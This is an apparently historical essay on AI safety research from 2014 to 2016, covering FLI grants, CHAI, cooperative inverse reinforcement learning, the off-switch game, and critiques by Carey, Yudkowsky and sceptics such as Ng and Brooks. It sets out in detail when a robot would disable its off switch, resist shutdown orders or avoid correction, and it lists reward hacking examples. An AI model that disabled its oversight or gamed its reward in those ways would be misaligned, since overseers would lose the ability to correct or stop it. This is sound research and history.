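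In one resulting paper, Liang, Fereshte Khani and Martin Rinard propose that a program should answer only when every rule that fits its training examples gives the same answer. For example, a program might learn the temperature below which roads freeze from one icy road at 2 degrees and one clear road at 8. Every threshold between 2 and 8 fits these examples. All of them predict ice at 1 degree and no ice at 9, but they give different answers at 5, so there the program answers "don't know". It makes no mistakes as long as the true rule is among those it considers. Unlike the usual guarantees of learning theory, this one holds even if later roads are quite unlike the ones the program learned from. However, the program may often decline to answer, and it will give wrong answers instead of declining if roads freeze for some reason other than temperature.

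Dietterich's $200,000 project dealt with dangers that a system's designer has not thought of. He proposed that a system should first rule out plans with unsafe outcomes and only then maximize utility. Suppose plan A is worth 100 but has a 5% chance of an accident, and plan B is worth 60 with almost no chance of one. An ordinary system whose objective omits accidents picks A, while Dietterich's would pick B. But nobody can put a probability on an accident they have not imagined, so his group worked on detecting anomalies, meaning situations so unlike the training data that the system should slow down and ask a person.

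### The profession's own meetings and journals

AAAI met in Austin, Texas, in the last week of January 2015, while the letter was still in the news. Russell spoke about the long-term future of AI to an audience that Conn put at about 500. Toby Walsh organised AAAI's first workshop on AI and ethics, where MIRI presented its paper on corrigibility and Kaj Sotala presented one on teaching machines human concepts. The programme for 29 January listed a debate on autonomous weapons between Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch and the roboticist Ron Arkin, with Dietterich as chair, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*.

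The workshop became annual, and the second, in Phoenix in February 2016, was more mathematical. Malo (2016) lists three MIRI papers there. In one, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled Russell's claim that a machine will strip resources from anything its objective leaves out. In another, Jessica Taylor proposed a "quantilizer", which picks at random from, say, the best 10% of the actions a person might take, instead of always taking the single best one. In that case, its expected harm is at most ten times that of a random choice among all those actions. A pure maximizer has no such limit, because the one action it picks may be the most harmful of all. At the main conference that month, Dietterich gave his presidential address, "Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence".

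The other conferences followed more slowly. At IJCAI in Buenos Aires in July 2015, the public event was the announcement of a letter about weapons, while Seth Baum, one of the grant recipients, held informal meetings on safety. NIPS held a symposium in Montreal on 10 December called "Algorithms Among Us: The Societal Impacts of Machine Learning". Dietterich opened it, FLI staff helped organise it, and the third panel discussed long-term research priorities. Workshops and symposia are the easiest part of a conference to get into, so they show that the organisers tolerated the subject and that it had an audience. Papers on the subject in the main proceedings, which are better evidence of acceptance, began to appear in 2016.

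Senior researchers mostly wrote commentary for the journals. In May 2015, *Nature* published four short pieces on the ethics of AI, including one by Russell asking researchers to take a position on autonomous weapons and one by Veloso on people and robots working together. In October, *Communications of the ACM* published an article by Dietterich and Horvitz on which risks deserved attention first. *AI Magazine* printed the January letter and the revised research agenda at the end of the year. None of these pieces reported an experiment or a theorem, but researchers who had never heard of MIRI read all three journals.

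Although LeCun thought an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely, he held a symposium on the future of AI at New York University in January 2016, with money from the Sloan Foundation, an established funder of science. Russell spoke at it. According to one participant's account on the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page, the public sessions were very upbeat. Over two further days in private, the guests discussed the time scales of AI risks and what "motivational systems" AI agents should have.

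### Stanford, the weapons letter and Cambridge

Many of the same people were behind three other projects in these years. Stanford announced Horvitz's One Hundred Year Study in December 2014, so the letter did not prompt it, though Horvitz had helped to plan the Puerto Rico conference. The study's first panel reported in September 2016 that it saw no imminent threat to humankind from AI.

On 28 July 2015, Russell and Walsh presented an FLI letter at IJCAI that called on governments to ban offensive autonomous weapons. By the end of the year, over 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed it, including six past presidents of AAAI. The January letter had not called for a ban on anything. The July letter concerned weapons that people would deliberately aim, so signing it is weak evidence of a researcher's views on superintelligence.

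The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, which its founders announced in December 2015, received £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, roughly twice FLI's first round of grants. Huw Price of CSER led it, and Bostrom, Russell and Murray Shanahan ran its branches at Oxford, Berkeley and Imperial College London. All four had attended the San Juan conference. The centre covered topics from the ethics of algorithms to value alignment, and this breadth probably made it easier for a general academic charity to support.

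### How small the sums were

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimated total spending on AI safety at $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. AI Impacts estimated that investment in AI start-ups was about $5 billion in 2016, or some $760 for every dollar spent on safety. According to the White House, the US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. McKinsey estimated that companies invested between $26 billion and $39 billion in AI in 2016. In December 2015, Musk and others pledged $1 billion to a new laboratory, OpenAI, a hundred times the gift to FLI.

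The shortage of money left individual researchers with small grants. The 32 project grants averaged about $149,000, often for three years. Open Philanthropy noted that many came to around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that $49,310 from FLI and a small sum from FHI would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. FLI had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that this deterred some strong applicants from leading institutions and partly explained why few grants went to deep learning, the most active part of AI.

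The programme may have had more influence through other funders' budgets. In 2014 Russell had thought NSF funding conceivable but unlikely. After the letter, an NSF programme director contacted him, and Russell argued that an NSF call for proposals on self-monitoring systems should include wording similar to FLI's. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence on government funders than it had thought. It also suspected a link with DARPA's explainable AI programme, but had no evidence of one.

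### New research or new labels?

Open Philanthropy wrote that it had become somewhat more concerned that researchers would relabel their existing work to fit a newly funded subject. It judged nine projects both promising and unlikely to have happened without the competition, and thought four others particularly likely to help the field grow. Another eight grants went to people in the effective altruism movement, the community of donors and researchers from which Open Philanthropy came, who would probably have done similar work anyway. It had low confidence in these judgements and named few projects, to avoid harming reputations.

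FLI's list of results, which outsiders can check, has 43 entries. Open Philanthropy described them as peer-reviewed papers, but several are working papers or technical reports. One entry, on self-improving systems, dates from 2013, two years before the grants.

Stefano Ermon of Stanford is the clearest example of a grantee who continued earlier work. He received $250,000 for reasoning methods with accuracy guarantees, and four of the 43 papers are on that subject. The basic method estimates how many solutions a problem has by adding random conditions, each of which eliminates about half of them. If a few solutions remain after ten conditions, there were probably a few thousand at the start, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Ermon had published on this approach in 2013, with Selman among his co-authors. The work fits FLI's rules because a self-driving car would benefit from sound probability estimates,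 but its direction did not change. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon likewise proposed to extend a verification tool that he had already used on an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

Veloso's CoBots already moved around the university's buildings on their own, and her group used the grant to teach them to describe in words what they had done and why. Dietterich also built on earlier work. He had studied anomaly detection before 2015, and in his project it became part of a general account of how AI systems should act when their designers have overlooked something.

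Some of the research was new. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI studied a robot that earns more by working outdoors than indoors, but which people carry inside whenever it rains. If it earns 1 outdoors and 0.6 indoors, but people interrupt half of its outdoor trips and it earns nothing for those, outdoor work averages only 0.5. The robot then learns to stay inside, so the interruptions have changed what it tries to do. Orseau and Armstrong proved that one standard learning method, Q-learning, does not pick up this bias in the long run, and that another, Sarsa, needs only a small change to avoid it. The paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, an established meeting in the field. Its question matters only to someone worried about machines that avoid correction, so the paper is unlikely to have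 continued an older project.

Universities also taught the subject. In spring 2016 Russell, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths taught a graduate course at Berkeley on "Human-Compatible AI", and Joshua Greene gave a seminar at Harvard subtitled "From Primordial Soup to Superintelligent Machines".

Most of the established professors seem to have applied their existing methods to a neighbouring problem, and few seem to have changed direction entirely, which is unsurprising for grants of $60,000 a year or less. Even the relabelled work is evidence that AI risk had gained academic legitimacy, because researchers don't relabel their work to match a subject that would embarrass them. AI risk embarrassed many researchers in early 2014, but by the summer of 2015 professors at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon were competing to have their work called AI safety.

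## 2016: the Center for Human-Compatible AI and its first mathematical results

The FLI grants of 2015 paid established professors for part of their time. On 29 August 2016, the University of California, Berkeley, announced a center devoted entirely to the subject, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), led by Stuart Russell. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy, granted it $5,555,550 over five years (CHAI, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016), more than four fifths of the combined value of all 37 FLI awards.

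Russell had told GiveWell in 2014 that the field lacked a technical framework. In 2016 he and three Berkeley colleagues began to develop one. That June they defined value alignment as a game between a person and a robot, and in November they used a small version of the game to study when a robot would let someone switch it off.

### The grant and the reasons for it

Seven professors joined Russell. Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at the University of Michigan. TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016) lists the Leverhulme Trust and FLI as further funders, and Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, adds DARPA. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell already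 had about $1.5 million over ten years from Leverhulme, $340,000 from FLI and $280,000 from DARPA, and had committed or would soon commit most of it to his own research and his students.

Open Philanthropy expected a centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety, discuss it and perhaps build a career in it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. It was studying how philanthropists had built academic fields, and had the impression that the successful philanthropists had very often funded centres.

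The grant also reflected Open Philanthropy's confidence in Russell himself. The funder thought he was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than "any comparably senior, mainstream academic of whom we are aware", and noted his good reputation throughout the field. The comparison shows how few senior academics were so focused on the problem, even though thousands of people, including most of the famous names in AI, had signed the open letter.

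Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later on. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so he still needed to raise more. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for an "Expedition" grant, worth roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy thought the competition was too strong to wait for the result.

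Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think its reputation in the field reasonably good. The spending condition was demanding, since $2 million was nearly twice the grant's yearly average. The condition about reputation was less strict, because the funder's own advisers would judge it. Open Philanthropy did not add the outcome to its grant page.

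The press took the news calmly. In a Los Angeles Times report, *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?*, Khan (2016) covered CHAI alongside a new centre at the University of Southern California that planned to use existing AI against problems such as the spread of HIV among homeless young people. Khan mentioned Hawking and Musk, and wrote that experts saw an overthrow of humanity "nowhere on the horizon". Russell talked about King Midas and said he wanted AI designs that guarantee people will be happy with the outcome.

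### A game with one shared reward

Inverse reinforcement learning was already an established technique. Russell had proposed it in 1998, and Abbeel had used it since 2004 to train robots from demonstrations. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argued that it has two faults as a method of value alignment. The first, illustrated by Russell's example of the morning coffee, is that the robot might come to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of maximizing the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

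The second fault is harder to fix. The standard method assumes that the person is doing the task as well as possible, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, point out the spare coffee and let the robot try, even if its first cups were bad.

They therefore defined a game for two players, a human and a robot, with a set of states *S*, a set of actions for each player, and a rule *T* that gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. The reward at each step is *R*(*s*, *h*, *r*; θ), where *s* is the state, *h* and *r* are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ is a list of numbers that describes what the human values. The first state and θ are drawn at random from a distribution *P*₀ that both players know, but only the human sees θ. Both players receive the same reward and try to maximize its expected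 sum over time, E[Σ γᵗ*R*(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *r*ₜ; θ)], where the discount factor γ, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less.

The robot and the human both get more reward if the robot learns θ, so both have a reason to communicate, and nobody has to program the robot to learn or the human to teach.

Games in which two players hold different information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player must consider everything the other may have seen. In this game, the only information the players don't share is θ, which the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single planner can work out the best strategies for both players by treating θ as a hidden part of the state. With 100 states and 10 possible values of θ, the planner must track 1,000 hidden states. The proof also shows that the robot needs to remember only the current state and the current probability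 of each value of θ, rather than the whole history of the game.

The problem remains hard because the planner has to choose an action for the human under every possible θ. With five actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, combinations at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

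### Why an expert is not the best teacher

The 2016 paper's main result about teaching uses a small example with paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any mix. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot infers only that θ is below 0.5, so its average estimate is 0.25, and it makes 90 staples. These are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, for a total of 46.92. But if the human makes one of each, worth exactly 1, the robot infers that θ is about 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first move but gains 4.1 on the second, for a total of 51.

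By the same calculation, making one of each is the better signal when 51 is greater than both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which is true for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A pure expert would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. The general theorem is that in some games of this kind, expert behaviour is not the human's best reply even to a robot that expects it. Designers should therefore expect that people may have good reasons not to simply demonstrate a task well.

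The experiment tested this in a simulated grid in which some squares were worth more than others. In the first half of each run, a program playing the human steered the robot while the robot inferred the rewards. Then the robot started from a random square and steered itself. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that square was. The teaching demonstrator visited both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features to learn, robots trained by the teaching demonstrator lost less reward and estimated the rewards more accurately than those trained by the expert.

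A follow-up varied how competent the robot expected the human to be. A moderate expectation worked best, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that would lead to the same perfect path.

The experiment had no human participants, so it confirms that the mathematics works in a less artificial case than the office supplies example, but it did not test how people teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also admitted that their planner assumes both players follow a strategy fixed in advance, which is "clearly infeasible in reality". The game also has only one human, so it does not address what a robot should do when people want different things.

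### The off-switch game

In Russell's example, a coffee machine disables its off switch because it is certain that fetching coffee is all that matters. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what changes if the machine is uncertain. The paper is by the same four researchers as before, and its first version is dated 24 November 2016, three months after the centre opened (Timelines, *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*).

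The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, telling the human what it plans to do and waiting to see whether the human presses the switch. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain what the action is worth to them.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot instead defers to a human who always judges correctly, the human allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human will use it only to stop a bad action.

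In general, the robot's incentive to defer is Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}, where *U* is the value of the action and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of that value. In the example, Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. The first theorem is that if the human is perfectly rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

The robot defers only because the human's decision depends on *U*. If lightning were equally likely to switch the robot off or spare it, waiting would be worth 1 and acting at once would be worth 2, so the robot would do better to act. Most earlier attempts to make a machine accept an off switch had treated the person pressing it much like lightning, and at best made the machine indifferent to being switched off.

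People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*. This is more than 2, the value of acting without deferring, only if *e* is below 0.4. At an error rate of 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, deferring is worth 1, so the robot disables the switch to serve the human better.

The limit of 0.4 equals the probability that the action is bad, as it does whenever the robot's probability *p* that the action is good is at least one half. Acting is then worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, so deferring is better exactly when *e* is below 1 − *p*. In this example, the robot defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

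| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Gain from deferring | Human error rate at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The last row illustrates Russell's old argument about fixed objectives. A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by deferring to a human who never makes mistakes, and does worse by deferring to one who sometimes does.

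The off-switch paper uses a milder model of human error, in which people often get trivial decisions wrong but rarely important ones, yet it reaches a similar conclusion. Its example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has quite good information about what it should do and the toddler does not.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot is most useful when it is exactly as unsure as the evidence warrants, so designers should not simply make robots as unsure as possible. A robot that is more unsure than this defers more readily but is worse at choosing what to propose. The loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from, so oversight probably reduces usefulness more as systems take on more complicated decisions.

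### If the robot has the wrong model

Both papers assume that the robot has the right list of possibilities for θ and roughly the right idea of how people's behaviour reflects their values. Much of the criticism since 2016 concerns what happens when either assumption is wrong.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a paper with funding from MIRI, gave the clearest example. A robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, with both values of θ equally likely. There is a one-in-ten chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, which makes the robot value the disaster at +54. Ordering a robot with this error to shut down has no effect, because it treats the order as information about θ, and it rates the risky action above both the safe one and shutting down for either value of θ.

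The disaster happens in 5% of cases and causes an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the people can hope to gain in the other cases. If the programmers instead program the robot to obey a shutdown order regardless of its calculations, the people can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9. Even this fails if the robot finds a way to avoid the situation in which they could give the order.

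Designers want an off switch mainly for when something else in the system has gone wrong, and programming errors are common. Carey concluded that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

Russell's own group had reached a partly similar view a few months earlier. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) defended some disobedience by proving that if people sometimes give orders against their own interests, a robot that works out what they want can do better for them than one that always obeys. As the robot learns more about what they want, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are right.

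But Milli and colleagues also found that a robot obeys too little if its model omits something people care about, and errs towards obedience if its model includes irrelevant extras. They recommended including too much in the model rather than too little. They also proposed a way to detect when a model probably lacks something. A robot that uses a particular simple estimate of θ should nearly always follow a person's first order, so if it is inclined to disobey that order, its model is probably missing something and it should obey. This catches one kind of error, and Carey replied that a system protected against some errors would still resist correction when it had others. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summed up the disagreement as whether conditional obedience was a feature or a bug.

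Errors can also arise in communication between the person and the robot. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example from Russell's *Human Compatible* in which an assistant called Rob must decide whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob estimates that the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. On average, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If Rob mishears yes as no and no as yes with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*. An error rate of 1.3% is enough to make Rob book without asking.

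Neth also doubts that Rob must value the answer. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximize expected utility and are certain to update their beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real system could at best approximate it. A designer might also prefer a system that gives extra weight to the worst case, which can make it rational to avoid information that might mislead.

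These results narrow the theorem without refuting it. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot playing the cooperative game shuts down when it should if several conditions hold, including that the human never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and that the robot knows what the human has observed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the original advice by showing that a robot with no uncertainty will not keep its off switch when the human is imperfect. Uncertainty about the objective therefore seems necessary, but a designer who relies on it alone assumes a good deal.

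### Once the robot has learned enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI objected that the robot's deference would be temporary. Instead of letting people switch it off, a robot unsure of what they want could disable the switch, study them until it had learned all it could, and then do what it thought best.

In the example with +10 and −10, deferring to a human who errs one time in ten is worth 5. If the robot can disable the switch and find out the action's true value by other means, it acts only when the action is good, which is worth 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this in their conclusion, listing as an important limitation that pressing the switch was the robot's only source of information.

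This does no harm if the robot's model is right, because the human also gets 6 instead of 5. But if the model is wrong, the robot will finish learning confident of the wrong answer, and nobody will be able to switch it off. The objection is therefore a more serious version of Carey's, because the error also gives the robot a reason to resist shutdown before it has done anything objectionable.

Russell replied in a short exchange with Yudkowsky, published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He thought MIRI had misunderstood the proposal. He argued that a robot could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had initially assigned zero probability to every better one. Before becoming certain, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If it planned only to keep observing, it could say so, and people would have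 no reason to stop it unless it was using scarce resources or blocking a railway line.

This is right about Bayesian reasoning, in which no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. But a robot can also go wrong when the true objective is among the possibilities it considers. The program that assumes people choose consistently would mistake a lapse at the doughnut shop for a love of doughnuts, and become more confident in that conclusion with every further lapse. Yudkowsky made the related point that a robot stops looking for evidence when it no longer expects to find any worth the effort, whether or not it has found the truth.

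Russell also replied that an objective slightly different from the true one might still give people 99.9% of what they could have had, far more than they would achieve by themselves. But this defines "slightly different" by the outcome, and in the earlier example with ten units of a resource, people lost everything when the objective left out a variable. Nobody has shown that a robot that learns its objective from behaviour will end up with one that is close by that measure.

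He also rejected the complaint that the proposal only moves the difficulty from writing down human values to writing down a rule for learning them. He said that if he were asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number, he would make real progress by writing down a correct algorithm instead of guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agreed that a learning rule would probably be much simpler than a full description of human values. But he argued that if the rule was wrong, the robot would not let anyone edit it.

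The blogger concluded that the two men differed over whether a robot could end up with a wrong model of people that could not be corrected. Russell described how to build a machine with the right goals, while Yudkowsky wanted one that people could still stop if its goals were wrong. The 2016 theorem links having the right goals to allowing a shutdown only while the robot still has something to learn from the person at the switch. Some researchers have since tried to ensure separately that people can stop the machine. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), for instance, adds a small set of utilities that reward a machine for keeping its switch working.

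### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually call these models assistance games. For years they solved only tiny ones. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, give two reasons why the method was rarely used. Planning under uncertainty about the goal seemed computationally infeasible, and the robot needs a realistic model of how people behave.

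Meanwhile, companies had settled on a different method for training AI assistants, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and the system learns to produce answers they rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues object that a system trained this way can earn a high rating by deceiving the rater, and has little incentive to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game, the score depends on what the person really wants, so the system gains nothing by deceiving them.

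The test used the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without being told the design. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each wrong block. A standard learning method failed because the assistant's early guesses were mostly wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. The new method trains the assistant to predict the player's actions and the rewards, then uses those predictions to search ahead, much as DeepMind's programs do in chess and Go.

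A simulated player finished 71% of a house with 200 building actions when working alone, and 80% with 158 actions when working with the assistant. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case the assistant built walls too high and, after the player broke a single block, removed the rest of the excess. These results are evidence that assistance games can produce helpful machines. They are not evidence about whether a capable machine would leave its off switch alone, because the assistant could only move around and place or break blocks.

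Work in 2026 has made some of the theory more practical. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a class of games that a computer can solve exactly, because the robot treats the person's first move as a deliberate signal and learns the goal from it at once. The paperclip example works the same way on a smaller scale. The general case remains intractable, but *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a version in which the person and the assistant learn to cooperate over many rounds.

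*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to assistants built on language models, which must decide when a question is worth asking. It also responds to the old objection about wrong models by testing the assistant on simulated users that deliberately differ from its internal model of the user. Ten years on, new results on assistance games appear every few months, but the approach has not replaced training on human ratings.

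### Papers that a referee could judge

The first paper on the cooperative game appeared in the main proceedings of the 2016 NIPS conference, as cited in the research agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). Earlier discussion of value alignment at the large AI conferences had mostly been in workshops and invited talks. Referees for the main proceedings have to judge whether theorems are correct and experiments are sound, and they could do that for the paperclip example without having an opinion about superintelligence.

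The paper's motive was explicit. It opens with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about the purpose we put into a machine, cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the first page, and ends by suggesting that we should put no specific purpose into the machine at all. But the referees may have accepted it as a contribution to robotics, where learning from demonstrations was an established subject. Its acceptance at NIPS is therefore good evidence that the profession would publish mathematics about value alignment, but weaker evidence that the profession shared the worry that motivated it.

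According to the acknowledgements, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead researcher on both 2016 papers, held a graduate fellowship from the National Science Foundation. The other support came from DARPA and Berkeley's vehicle research centre, as well as from FLI and CHAI. In early 2014 a doctoral student would have struggled to find a supervisor for this work, but two years later Hadfield-Menell had three professors as co-authors and government funding.

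*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), the other influential paper of that summer, came largely from industry. Three of the six researchers who wrote it worked at Google Brain and one at OpenAI. The other two, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, had attended the San Juan conference as students. The paper, published in June, listed research problems related to "accidents", meaning unintended harm caused by a machine-learning system, and illustrated each problem with an office cleaning robot.

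| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone, because asking the owner about every object takes too long |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

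The first problem is Russell's point about omitted variables, put in machine learning terms. No designer can list everything a robot might knock over. A robot penalized for any change to its surroundings would also try to stop people from changing things. Comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing is better, although "doing nothing" is a poor standard for a robot that is already carrying something heavy.

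Amodei and colleagues discussed the cooperative game as one possible answer to side effects, but judged that practical systems of that kind were still far off. They also did not endorse Russell's larger claims, arguing that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" of superintelligent agents to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so could lead to needless speculation.

Such caution probably widened the audience, because an engineer who found talk of superintelligence silly could still want a robot that does not knock over vases, and each problem came with suggested experiments. It also left things out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the problems with failures of real systems and found that existing frameworks did not adequately cover important parts of those failures.

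## 2014 to 2016: AI researchers who disagreed, and the replies

Amodei and colleagues thought engineers could study accidents without bringing up superintelligence. Several well-known AI researchers went further and told the public that the danger was imaginary, or so remote that nobody should spend time on it. Most of them were answering Hawking and Musk rather than Russell. Two of them, Etzioni and LeCun, had signed the open letter.

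### Too far away to work on

Andrew Ng, founder of the Google Brain project and by then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known objection. He said in a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might be dying of pollution there in a few hundred years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that he made the comparison again at a San Francisco conference in March 2016. He later told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI covered up a more serious problem, the loss of jobs.

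Ng put the danger hundreds or even thousands of years away because he thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. He gave the example of machine translation, where programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He was right that people learn from much less text. But translation programs improved greatly in the following years while still needing vast amounts of text, so this difference was a poor guide to how long machines would take to catch up.

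He also said he did not know how to work productively on something so distant. That complaint was reasonable in early 2015, and close to what Russell had told GiveWell about the missing technical framework. It was less reasonable by the end of 2016, because researchers had by then published theorems about off switches and suggested experiments with cleaning robots. Russell later replied in *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

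Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, gave more detailed reasons for thinking the danger was distant. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), published on his next company's website and then on Robohub, he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He wrote that a Roomba circles over one spot until it no longer detects dirt rattling in its suction system, but it does not know that people or houses exist. Similarly, a deep-learning program could pick out pictures of cats without knowing that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders.

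Brooks doubted that faster computers would supply the missing understanding. Aircraft had flown for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, by working out the mathematics of stalling. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (Brooks 2015), he added that people misjudge both the promise and the danger of AI when they see a machine do one thing well and credit it with wider competence. In a video quoted in The Robot Report, he called existing AI systems "very narrow tools". Manuela Veloso agreed, predicting in CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* that a robot that plays excellent soccer in 2050 will not know how to scramble eggs.

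This is a good argument against imminent danger but a weaker one against Russell's claim about objectives, because Brooks listed what a *malevolent* machine would need. A machine with a faulty objective can do harm without knowing that people exist. It doesn't need to understand people well enough to outwit them until they try to stop it.

Brooks's own evidence also weakens his forecast. He cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts and non-experts made similar predictions, very often that it was 15 to 25 years off. He concluded that everyone was guessing, but that would also apply to a forecast of centuries. A month later, MIRI's Luke Muehlhauser drew the more consistent conclusion in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, where he argued that people should distrust confident claims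 that human-level AI is either near or very far away.

AI systems have since overcome several of the obstacles these researchers named. In a late 2014 article, which his university department excerpted as UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Etzioni wrote that programs could not pass fourth-grade science tests. In 2019 a program from his institute scored over 90% on the text-only multiple-choice questions of an eighth-grade exam. Today's language models can explain why a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, and a single model can translate, plan and write software. These advances required new designs, but they also depended heavily on the extra computing power that Brooks expected to achieve little.

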